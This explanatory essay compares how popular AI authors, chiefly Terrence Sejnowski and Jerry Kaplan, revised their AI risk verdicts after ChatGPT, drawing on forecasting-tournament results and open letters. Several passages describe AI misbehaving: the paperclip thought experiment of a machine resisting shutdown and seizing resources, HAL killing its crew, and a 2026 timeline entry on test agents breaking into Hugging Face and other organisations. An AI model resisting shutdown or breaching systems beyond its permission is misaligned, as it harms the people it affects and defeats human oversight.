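# Popular AI authors who revised their risk verdicts after ChatGPT

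## The books, the authors and how to tell whether a verdict changed

Popular books on artificial intelligence (AI) usually discuss whether the technology could end in disaster. Before the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several well-known scientists and entrepreneurs reassured their readers in such books. They wrote that the machines of the day were narrow and brittle and that frightening ones were a long way off. Some of them have since returned to the subject. Terrence Sejnowski, Jerry Kaplan, Melanie Mitchell, Gary Marcus, Toby Walsh and Douglas Hofstadter all spoke or wrote about AI both before and after ChatGPT's release, so a reader can compare their earlier and later risk verdicts. A risk verdict is an author's overall judgement of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how seriously readers should take that possibility.

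| Author | Field | Main book before ChatGPT | Main books or essays since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrence Sejnowski | Computational neuroscience | *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018) | *ChatGPT and the Future of AI* (2024) |
| Jerry Kaplan | Computer science; founder of technology companies | *Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2016) | *Generative Artificial Intelligence: What Everyone Needs to Know* (2024) |
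| Melanie Mitchell | Computer science and complex systems | *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) | Essays in *Science* and in her newsletter |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive science | *Rebooting AI* (2019, with Ernest Davis) | *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) and a newsletter |
| Toby Walsh | AI research | *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022) | *Faking It* (2023) and *God AI* |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Cognitive science | *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) | Interviews and an essay in *The Atlantic* (2023) |

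Some pairs are easier to compare than others. Kaplan's two books belong to the same Oxford series and have nearly the same title, so comparing them is about as controlled as a comparison of books can be. Hofstadter's famous book came out more than forty years before ChatGPT, and Walsh's only months before. Walsh's was his third for a general audience, according to *Toby Walsh*, his profile on the OECD's AI policy site. Marcus wrote the first book with a co-author and the second alone. Mitchell's later views are spread over essays, which leave less room for qualifications than a book does.

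### Terms and a thought experiment

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Training at this scale produced programs that can draft essays, write computer code and hold a conversation. Much of the disagreement among AI researchers is about whether a machine that predicts text this well understands any of it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed them at nearly all. Neither term has an agreed test, so two authors who disagree about whether AGI is near may mean different things by it. Some writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can improve its own design might start a runaway process in which each version speeds up the next. They call this an intelligence explosion, or the singularity.

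Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool, say to run a fraud or design a weapon, while misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals its makers did not intend. Harms also differ in scale. Present harms are the damage AI already does, such as misinformation, bias, surveillance and lost jobs. A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or social collapse, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. People in the field sometimes summarize their view as a "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI will lead to extinction or something comparable, though definitions vary.

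Nearly every discussion of misalignment mentions the paperclip example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in a 2003 paper and made famous in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Somebody builds a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts with the factory, then works out that more metal, energy and computers would mean more paperclips, so it sets about getting them. It also stops people from switching it off, because that would mean fewer paperclips. Eventually, without hating anyone, it turns the Earth and its inhabitants into paperclips and the machinery for making them.

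The story assumes that great intelligence can serve a stupid goal, that almost any goal gives a machine reason to gather resources and resist a shutdown, and that this particular machine has enough power to get its way. Sceptics dispute different parts of it. Some reply that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would be clever enough to see that its owner never wanted this outcome. Defenders answer that knowing what somebody wants is different from caring about it. Other sceptics doubt that anyone would give such a machine that much power, or accept the story but think such machines are centuries away. A sudden jump in what chatbots can do bears most directly on that last claim. Its relevance to the other replies is much more arguable, so it matters which reply an author originally relied on.

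### Five points of comparison

Asking whether an author has "become more worried" rarely gets far, because worry bundles together judgements that can move separately. Five of them are worth keeping apart:

- the worst outcome considered, meaning the gravest thing the author treats as possible, from mass unemployment up to extinction;
- its likelihood, over some stated period and on some stated assumptions;
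- timing, or when systems capable of causing it might arrive;
- the route to harm, which may run through misuse, misalignment or an accumulation of present harms;
- the remedy, anything from more research to regulation, a pause or a ban.

Anna Berg, an invented author and roboticist, writes in 2017 that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. If it does arrive, she gives a 1 per cent chance that it escapes human control and kills everyone before that date. She recommends public funding for safety research. In 2024 she publishes the same views, except that she now gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. Newspapers report that a leading sceptic has changed her mind.

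Berg has changed her mind a lot about timing, but not about the worst outcome (extinction), the route to it (misalignment) or the remedy (research money). Whether her estimate of likelihood has changed depends on the question. She still puts the chance that AGI, once built, would cause extinction at 1 per cent. But because she now expects AGI sooner, her implied chance of an AI extinction by 2050 has risen fivefold, from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. An interviewer could correctly report that she is "five times more worried" or "no more worried than before". A likelihood without a period and a condition is therefore hard to compare with anything, and popular authors often supply neither. When they write "remote" or "not something to lose sleep over", the reader has to guess whether they mean that the machine is unlikely to arrive or unlikely to do harm.

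### What counts as a change

A verdict has changed when an author answers the same question differently from before. The clearest evidence is an author's own account of the old view, the new view and the reason for the change. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI systems, gave such an account in April 2023, in remarks collected by Matuschak in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk*. Bengio had just signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. He wrote that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier, but that an unexpected acceleration had changed his opinion.

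Most cases are less clear. An author may hold exactly the same beliefs but change emphasis, for example by giving misinformation fifty pages instead of five. This may only reflect what readers were asking about that year, though it does change the impression they take away. An author may also change topic. A book about generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) has a narrower subject than a book about AI in general, so if it leaves out superintelligence, the omission is weak evidence either that the author's beliefs changed or that they stayed the same.

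Marketing can also mislead, because publishers have a large say in titles, subtitles and jacket copy, and may advertise urgent warnings to sell a book whose chapters are quite mild. The verdict should be judged by the text, specifically the passages where the author returns to the old question. If those passages don't contradict anything in the earlier book, the verdict has probably not changed.

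### What the authors could react to

Dates matter here, because nobody can respond to an event that has not happened yet.

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a markedly stronger model. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, publishes an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months.
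- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, publishes a one-sentence statement ranking "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute launches a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.
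- July 2026: AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was running in a cyber-security test break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined in. On 30 July the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.
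- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigns and warns that AI could kill all humans, as NDTV reported.

Sejnowski, Kaplan and Marcus published their later books in 2024. If those books don't mention agents breaking into companies, the omission reflects only when the authors wrote them.

### Who signed, and what a signature shows

The three open letters are poor evidence of whether an author's verdict changed. A signature ties a person to a position on a known date, but looking up the six authors yields little.

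Marcus signed the pause letter of March 2023. TIME named him as a signatory when the letter came out, and he confirmed it two months later in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. Whether the other five signed is unconfirmed. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), lists 31,810 signatures, with a form for adding one and an address for people who think their names are there by mistake.

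The Center for AI Safety was stricter about the extinction statement. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified signatories by email or personal contact. None of the six is among the first two hundred names on the official *Statement on AI Risk*, which lists hundreds more. The Kaplan among those two hundred is Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, not Jerry Kaplan. The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks* noted that Marcus, who had recently appeared before the Senate, was absent from the signatories at launch.

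*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's launch announcement for the 2025 statement, mentions none of the six. The institute's website now dates the announcement to March 2026. It names about two dozen well-known supporters, including Bengio, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. The institute had more than 15,000 signatures on launch day and later counted 134,015, so a person's absence from the announcement is very little evidence that they didn't sign.

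The one certain signature left is Marcus's, and he qualified it. CIO Dive quoted his testimony that he took the letter "spiritually not literally". He was unsure that anyone needed to pause work on systems beyond GPT-4, which was the letter's one concrete demand, but he agreed with its emphasis on safety and reliability. The letter also raised concerns about propaganda, the automation of jobs, and nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and someone who shared any one of them could sign in good conscience. On the five points of comparison, a signature on the pause letter is evidence mainly about remedy, and in Marcus's case only weak evidence.

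Even signing the extinction statement, despite its explicit wording, may not show that someone believed AI could cause extinction. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist who teaches at Harvard, signed it. Like the six, he had written a popular book before ChatGPT that touched on AI, *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). Two days after the statement's launch, amid headlines that experts feared extinction, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*: "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had read the statement as a comparison, grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons as risks that deserve serious effort but not panic, and he admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction".

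Schneier addressed four of the five points, leaving out likelihood. His worst outcome was a catastrophe short of extinction. He agreed with three other commentators that runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance nobody could predict. The harm he described would come through bad incentives, hacking and machines that act directly on the physical world, and as a remedy he asked for about as much effort as governments spend on future pandemics. He then quoted, as what he still thought, a passage from his 2018 book in which he called himself "less worried about AI" and regarded fear of it mostly as a mirror of society. Any tally of names would count him as a convert because he signed a statement about extinction after ChatGPT, but his verdict had hardly changed in five years. He ended by resolving not to sign group statements again.

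It may well be true that Schneier was careless and that most signatories meant what they signed, but people who agreed on the sentence disagreed about nearly everything that followed from it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed it after criticising the pause letter for lacking technical nuance. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out the contrast with some amusement, since the new text was only 22 words long. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides those who worry about AI into a camp that wants its own side to build superintelligence first, and safely, and a camp that wants nobody to race for it. Members of both camps signed in 2023, and the post argues that the 2025 statement finally separates them.

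I think this is right about remedy up to a point, because a signature from 2025 shows that the signatory wants a halt under present conditions.

Even so, supporters interpret the demand differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that it was not a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary from the week of the launch, interprets it as ruling out any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. A signature in 2025, like one in 2023, also doesn't show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, because someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 can both want a halt.

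A missing signature is even harder to interpret. The person may disagree, dislike one clause, share Schneier's new policy on group statements, or never have received an invitation. The letters are therefore useful mostly as dated occasions when some of the six authors explained their positions, and those explanations are better evidence than the signatures.

Most readers can get some of the books only in excerpts or through reviews and interviews. Reviewers' paraphrases tend to keep a striking claim and drop the condition attached to it. An author's own words on the old question deserve more trust than any summary of them, including one the author gives on a publicity tour.

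A more serious problem is that some authors are missing altogether. Someone who wrote a reassuring book in 2017 and never returned to the subject left no second verdict to compare. That author may have seen no reason to revise the book, changed their mind completely but chosen not to publicize it, or moved on to other work. Writers with something new to say have more reason to publish again than writers who would repeat themselves, so any sample of returning authors probably overrepresents those who changed their minds. We therefore can't tell from the six who did return what share of popular AI authors changed their minds after ChatGPT.

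## Terrence Sejnowski: from The Deep Learning Revolution to ChatGPT and the Future of AI

Terrence Sejnowski has worked since the 1980s on neural networks, the loosely brain-like programs behind today's AI systems. He holds a chair at the Salk Institute in California and is a professor at the University of California at San Diego. In 1985 he, Geoffrey Hinton and David Ackley published a way to train a type of neural network they called the Boltzmann machine. Hinton has since become the most famous scientist warning about AI, while Sejnowski has remained an optimist.

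### What he wrote in 2018

*The Deep Learning Revolution* is mostly a history, partly personal, of how neural networks went from an unfashionable idea to the dominant one. Sejnowski discusses existential threats briefly, early in the book. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, and Stephen Hawking and others were warning publicly that AI might end humanity. Sejnowski responded that people had so far managed to prevent nuclear weapons from blowing up the world, and that humanity had also survived gene-splicing, which biologists had feared would let deadly organisms loose. He thought machine learning was a modest threat compared with either, and he expected people to adapt to it.

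The argument that humanity copes with dangerous inventions depends very little on what machines could do in 2018. An author who relied on it could therefore keep the same view after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while one who had told readers not to worry because computers can't hold a conversation had to revisit that reasoning.

### The argument of 2024

The sequel came out on 29 October 2024. Sejnowski (2024), in *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*, devotes one of fourteen chapters to superintelligence and the next to regulation. Built In's *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), an excerpt that appeared the day before the book, contains a complete argument about the danger:

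1. Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on all sorts of subjects) rate the danger from AI much lower than AI experts do, and the experts stayed just as pessimistic after learning this.
2. Nobody has data on superintelligence, so such guesses rest only on prior beliefs, as they do in debates about extraterrestrial life.
3. Imagining the worst cases and preparing for them is probably a good idea anyway, though superintelligence might also make people healthier and richer and prevent catastrophes of human making.
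4. Nobody foresaw what the internet would do to society, and nobody can foresee the long-run effects of large language models. But people found a way to control nuclear weapons and are adapting to the internet, so they should be able to live with AI.
5. Thinking all this through doesn't require a moratorium. Nobody predicts an evil superintelligence in the next six months, and if researchers in the West stopped, researchers in other countries would continue.
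6. The right attitude is caution without alarm. Readers should go forward optimistically, "expect surprises and prepare for unintended consequences".

Sejnowski also finds it curious that some of the people most afraid of superintelligence deny that today's language models are intelligent at all. This may be a fair criticism of particular people, but the two beliefs are compatible, because someone can think ChatGPT understands nothing and still fear a different kind of future machine.

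### The forecasting tournament

Sejnowski writes that The Economist asked 15 AI experts and 89 superforecasters to assess extinction risks. The magazine covered the subject in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, but the Forecasting Research Institute, not the magazine, ran the study. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022.

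The economist Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, explained the design to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters had earned the name in earlier research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which they spent a year or two forecasting things such as the winner of a foreign election or the price of gold. The experts worked or published on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar subjects. Everyone first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' conclusions. At each stage they could revise their forecasts and had to write down their reasons. The organisers awarded prizes for explanations that teammates found useful.

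Nobody could check a forecast for 2100 in 2022, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers. They hoped that people who are good at this are also good at forecasting.

Rose Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The final medians were:

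| AI causes... | By | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29 or 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a catastrophe | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| a catastrophe | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| a catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| extinction | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| extinction | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

So there were about twice as many AI experts as Sejnowski says. He calls their estimates "almost an order of magnitude higher", which is about right for extinction by 2100, where they were eight times higher, but somewhat overstates the difference for catastrophe, where they were between five and six times higher.

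His claim that the experts' pessimism did not change needs a larger correction. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in the first, private round the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.5 per cent. By the end, the figures were 3 and 0.38 per cent. The experts had halved their estimate, while the superforecasters had moved further away from them. Sejnowski's account would give readers the false impression that the experts stubbornly ignored a better-calibrated crowd.

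Karger doesn't make much of this drop. Reassuring news about AI safety work might have caused it, and he distrusts the test showing that it was statistically significant, because the participants had been talking to each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the study, concludes that neither side materially moved the other. Sejnowski's general point therefore holds, even if his wording is inaccurate.

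A bigger problem is that Sejnowski's evidence on how worried people should be comes from forecasters who had never seen ChatGPT, even though his book is about what ChatGPT means for the future of AI. According to Hadshar, the participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released it.

It's also hard to know how representative either group was. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, citing the full report, pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Both facts suggest that the experts' figures may be too high to represent the whole profession. Three superforecasters told Karger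 they wouldn't take part because they didn't consider the risks real, while he suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part.

### Does a lack of data justify calm?

Sejnowski's view that people without data fall back on their prior beliefs fits the tournament well. Participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes such as asteroids, where the geological record gives some idea of the rate. Experts and superforecasters gave virtually the same answer, about 0.004 per cent. They disagreed on AI and nuclear war, where nobody has a rate to start from. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for biological and nuclear risks, which may partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already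 believed because nobody would ever prove them wrong.

The size of the numbers may depend partly on how the organisers asked. In a parallel survey, members of the public gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. After the organisers showed them the known probabilities of some other rare events and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The second answer isn't necessarily the true one, because several respondents in a follow-up seem simply to have picked the lowest number on the list.

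But Sejnowski goes too far when he says that guesses without data depend *only* on prior beliefs. The Economist opened its article with a counterexample. Before the first atomic test in 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered his colleagues a bet on whether the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. They had no data because nobody had ever set off an atomic bomb, but Hans Bethe had used physics to calculate that such a fire was almost certainly impossible. There's no calculation like Bethe's for superintelligence, but people can examine the arguments about it. The tournament's participants disagreed about whether AI would keep improving as companies made systems larger, whether engineers could give it human values, and whether governments would keep it away from critical systems. Some of the answers will become clear long before 2100.

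The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers are now known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters, whom Sejnowski's readers would naturally find reassuring, underestimated it more.

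This weakens the argument that the superforecasters' record on elections and gold is a reason to trust them on AI. But it doesn't show that the experts are right about the danger, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones.

If Sejnowski is right that there's no telling which group to believe, a reader might split the difference, which gives a 7 per cent chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. That is closer to the experts' figure than some would expect, and it is not reassuring. Karger objects to splitting the difference because both groups could be wrong in the same direction, but that leaves the reader with a wider range of possibilities, some of them worse. Not knowing the odds is as much a reason to distrust anyone who is certain that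 things will be fine as anyone who is certain of doom.

The optimists in the tournament seem to have felt this too. When the organisers asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential disasters, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. In a later project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 sceptics (nine of them superforecasters) spent part of April and May 2023 arguing with 11 people who were worried about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1 per cent, and the worried group put it at 25 per cent. But for a broader set of terrible outcomes, including extinction, over the next thousand years, the sceptics said 30 per cent and the worried group 40, so most of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing.

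All this is good support for Sejnowski's advice to plan for the worst cases, but much weaker support for his confidence that the plans will work.

### Nuclear weapons and the internet

That confidence depends on the two precedents, and the nuclear one also gives reason to worry. Sejnowski treats nuclear weapons as a problem that people have found a way to control, but according to Hadshar, the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 per cent, nearly twice their figure for AI. If AI turns out like nuclear weapons, even these optimists' estimate implies a 1-in-25 chance of mass death this century.

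Eighty years without a nuclear war are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, the world would still get through eighty years without one about 45 per cent of the time, but the chance of such a war between 2025 and 2100 would be more than half. Sejnowski is puzzled that experts stay pessimistic about nuclear war despite eighty years of data. This may be partly because experts can't tell from the data whether the risk has been fairly low or the world has been lucky.

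The nuclear precedent does show that frightening predictions can fail and that governments sometimes respond well to danger. But they relied on treaties, inspections and limits on who may have the materials. These worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to make and easy to count, while anyone who gets hold of an AI model can copy it. A bomb also has no aims of its own, so the history of nuclear weapons doesn't show whether people can handle misalignment.

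Sejnowski also quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer told a hearing in 1954 that when scientists see something technically attractive, they build it first and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Sejnowski offers this as guidance for AI, but this habit is what worries people about AI laboratories.

Sejnowski acknowledges that the internet's designers hoped for a purer form of democracy and did not anticipate fake news, echo chambers or viral propaganda. He says people are adapting to these, and perhaps they are. They can adapt because nearly everyone survives fake news and can notice the problem and try something else. People can't adapt this way to a harm that is fatal the first time, so the internet is a poor guide to extinction risk, even if it is a decent guide to present harms. And if nobody can imagine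 the long-run consequences of language models, as Sejnowski says, he can't know that people will be able to adapt to them.

### The case against a moratorium

Sejnowski doesn't name the March 2023 pause letter in the excerpt, but his "six months" matches the length of the proposed pause. He misunderstands the purpose of a pause when he replies that nobody expects an evil superintelligence in that time. Supporters hope to use the time to prepare for later systems.

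His argument about competition is stronger. If only Western researchers stopped, he says, others might take the lead. As a military example, he says that AI has already beaten the best human fighter pilots in dogfights, and that swarms of autonomous drones will fly alongside pilots in the next big war. This competition is a reason to doubt that a pause would hold, but also a reason to worry, because an arms race is one way AI could contribute to a catastrophe. In the 2023 project, members of the worried group said that a long war between major powers would change their estimates of the danger more than almost any other event they considered.

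In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began a moratorium on nuclear testing without a treaty. It broke down, as Sejnowski would predict. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. But in 1963 the three original powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Much of the control of nuclear weapons has consisted of agreements like this one, so it's awkward to cite that control as grounds for hope while treating a collective halt as unworkable.

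### Hinton, and where Sejnowski stands

Hinton announced in May 2023 that he was leaving Google. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton left partly because of his age, 75, and partly because he had changed his mind about the relationship between humans and digital intelligence. He was still raising concerns in March 2026, when he told Fortune that technology companies care about short-term profits, not where AI ends up (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*).

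Hinton also uses the nuclear comparison, but for the opposite purpose. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he says that everybody would lose if AI took over, just as everybody would lose a nuclear war. If he's right, rival countries have a selfish reason to cooperate on this danger, and Sejnowski's assumption that others would race ahead looks weaker.

Sejnowski doesn't mention Hinton, his old collaborator, in the excerpt. The closest he comes to answering him is his remark that "naysayers have existed throughout history". That description fits Hinton poorly, since he spent decades promoting neural networks when most of the field had written them off. The two men disagree about what counts as evidence. Hinton changed his mind because of something he came to believe about the machines, while Sejnowski reasons from how people have coped with earlier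 inventions.

The topics listed for Skeptic's *From ChatGPT to AGI*, an October 2024 conversation, include the claim that there is no such thing as "the" singularity, because there have been many and more will come. Either Sejnowski or his host, Michael Shermer, may have coined the phrase, but it expresses the same attitude as the book, that AI is one more upheaval in a long series. Closer To Truth's interview *Terrence Sejnowski on AI* covers the dangers of AI and how to steer it responsibly, but it is undated, so it can't show that his view has changed since his datable verdict of autumn 2024.

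The worst outcome Sejnowski describes is somewhat worse in the second book than in the first. In 2018 he ranked machine learning well below nuclear weapons as a threat. In 2024 he put AI on a level with the bomb, though only in half a sentence, writing that the new era would have a dark side, "just as physics created atomic bombs".

Sejnowski gave no probability in either discussion, and his only firm claim about timing was that superintelligence is not six months away. He still sees misuse and unforeseen side effects as the main routes to harm. When he describes superintelligence going wrong, he mentions "evil purposes" but not misalignment.

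Sejnowski's position changed most clearly on how to respond to AI's risks. In 2018 he thought it was enough that people would adapt. By 2024 he wanted them to imagine the worst and prepare contingency plans, and he had considered and rejected a moratorium. He is more willing to take precautions but not noticeably more afraid, and his basic reason for not being afraid is the same one he gave before ChatGPT.

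## Jerry Kaplan: two Oxford guides, eight years apart

ChatGPT left Sejnowski's case for calm intact because that case hardly depended on what machines could do, whereas Jerry Kaplan's did. In 2016 Kaplan told the public that AI was a collection of specialised tools and that nobody was on the way to building a generally intelligent machine. He has since given up that view but remains just as dismissive of an AI takeover.

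Jerry Kaplan earned one of the first doctorates in AI, in 1979, and later co-founded several Silicon Valley companies, according to Lehmann (2026) in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*. One of them, Teknowledge, was among the first to sell expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. He now teaches at Stanford about the social and economic effects of AI.

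### The questions in each book

Both guides consist of short answers to questions that a layperson might ask. The Czech book database obalkyknih.cz reproduces the contents pages of the first, and setting them beside those of the second shows which worries Kaplan thought he had to address each time. ("GAI" is his abbreviation for generative AI.)

| Subject | 2016 guide | 2024 guide |
|---|---|---|
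| The singularity | "What is the 'singularity'?" and "When might the singularity occur?" | "Should we be concerned about 'superintelligence' and the 'singularity'?" |
| Runaway machines | "Is runaway superintelligence a legitimate concern?" | Covered by the question above |
| Loss of control | "Will artificially intelligent systems ever get loose and go wild?" | "What is the 'alignment problem'?" |
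| Obedience to rules | "Can't we just program computers to obey the law?" | "Why can't we just program GAIs to obey the law and other rules?" |
| Weapons | No question | "Are 'killer robots' just around the corner?" |
| Reducing the risks | "How can we minimize the future risks?" | Two questions on regulation |

The 2016 book devotes about a dozen of its 156 pages to the singularity, runaway machines and how to reduce the risks, in a final chapter on possible future impacts. The 2024 book covers superintelligence and the singularity in a single question, in a chapter on risks and dangers that also covers disinformation and bias. Kaplan no longer asks when the singularity might occur, but that may be because the second book has a narrower subject.

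The questions about obedience are more revealing, because they suggest Kaplan learned that building safety rules into a machine is harder than he had thought. In November 2016 somebody asked him about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crew to protect its mission. He found the premise laughable and asked how hard it would be for an engineer to build in the rule that killing people is a bad idea, whatever the mission, though he added that researchers were still working out how to do this sensibly. In the 2024 guide he takes it for granted that nobody can simply program the rules in, and he devotes another question to why "jailbreaking" (tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules) is such a difficult problem.

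### The argument of 2016

Kaplan made his HAL remark in a public conversation in New York, which Carnegie Council's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records in full. Earlier that evening he had dismissed warnings from Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, mainly because AI was not their speciality. Michael Kaufman, an audience member, objected that this didn't explain why superintelligence was no threat, and asked for three or four reasons.

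Kaplan replied that people had seen each of AI's famous successes, at chess, on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in self-driving cars and at Go, as a step towards a machine that could do anything, but engineers had solved each problem with different tools. He compared this to someone who can't see into a kitchen full of gadgets and imagines a marvellous mechanical chef inside. He also denied that intelligence is a single scale on which machines could overtake people. AGI reminded him of medieval attempts to turn lead into gold. He saw "not a shred of evidence" that anyone was on the path to superintelligence, and thought there was better reason to worry about aliens, since they could land at any minute.

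Kaufman then asked about the next 80 or 100 years. Kaplan said he couldn't tell. He said someone might come up with something, but it would have to be very different from existing methods. He compared current work to climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the Moon.

He was also reluctant to call programs intelligent, though sources differ on how reluctant. Carnegie Council's *Humans Need Not Apply* (2016), which introduces a talk he gave that January, summarizes his view as that machines are not intelligent but their programmers are. By November he was more careful, saying that nobody really knows what human intelligence is, so it's unclear whether a program's methods have anything to do with it. He was willing to say that a computer "thinks" if this meant logical inference, but he insisted that machines were not creative in the human sense.

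Soon afterwards he made a similar case to fellow computer scientists in *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, which describes the fear of machines escaping control as a "misguided perception" that was not widespread among AI researchers. His claim about researchers would have been harder to defend after May 2023, when Hinton, Bengio and many of their colleagues signed the extinction statement.

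### What he revised

Kaplan's main message to his New York audience was that AI isn't magic and that nobody was building "ever more general technologies" to rival humans. But in January 2024 he told Publishers Weekly that generative AI was "much more general" than earlier systems. The same program could draft an essay, explain how to change a tyre and diagnose an illness.

He went further in *This is gonna change everything*, an interview with Huawei's magazine about the second guide. He said a system that trains itself on trillions of words becomes "in a way, generally intelligent". He also called such systems creative, "for lack of a better word", and thought generative AI might prove to be the most important invention in human history. The guide predicts a "new Renaissance", as Kirkus Reviews' *Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports, and declares software engineering in its present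 form dead. When Mounk interviewed him in September 2026 for *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he introduced Kaplan as someone who had argued that something like AGI may already exist, a position far from the earlier comparison to alchemy.

Kaplan had told his New York audience that neural networks owed their success to faster computers and more data, not to great scientific advances. He explains ChatGPT in a similar way, saying that developers combined a couple of technical ideas and scaled the systems up, and that to the companies' own surprise the systems started to make sense. He could claim that he was partly right in 2016, because large language models use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published only in 2017. But the transformer is a kind of neural network, and neural networks turned out to be capable of much more than he had thought.

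His claim that intelligence is not a single scale has held up little better. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the same claim, and Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that later versions of GPT are more intelligent than earlier ones in any ordinary sense of the word, and that their successors will at some point be more intelligent than people. Kaplan no longer disputes that the later versions are more intelligent, which is hard to deny. Alexander's claim about their successors is a forecast, and even if it comes true, it doesn't show that such machines would harm anyone. Kaplan argues separately that they wouldn't.

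### "There is no 'they'"

That argument is that machines don't want anything. Generative AI may seem empathetic, or lie to cover up a mistake, but Kaplan told Publishers Weekly that it has no thoughts, feelings or desires of its own: "There is no 'they,' so 'they' are not coming for 'us.'" He made the same point in 2016, joking that he wasn't worried about robots buying up Manhattan and drinking all the fine wine, and he was still joking about the wine when he talked to Mounk ten years later.

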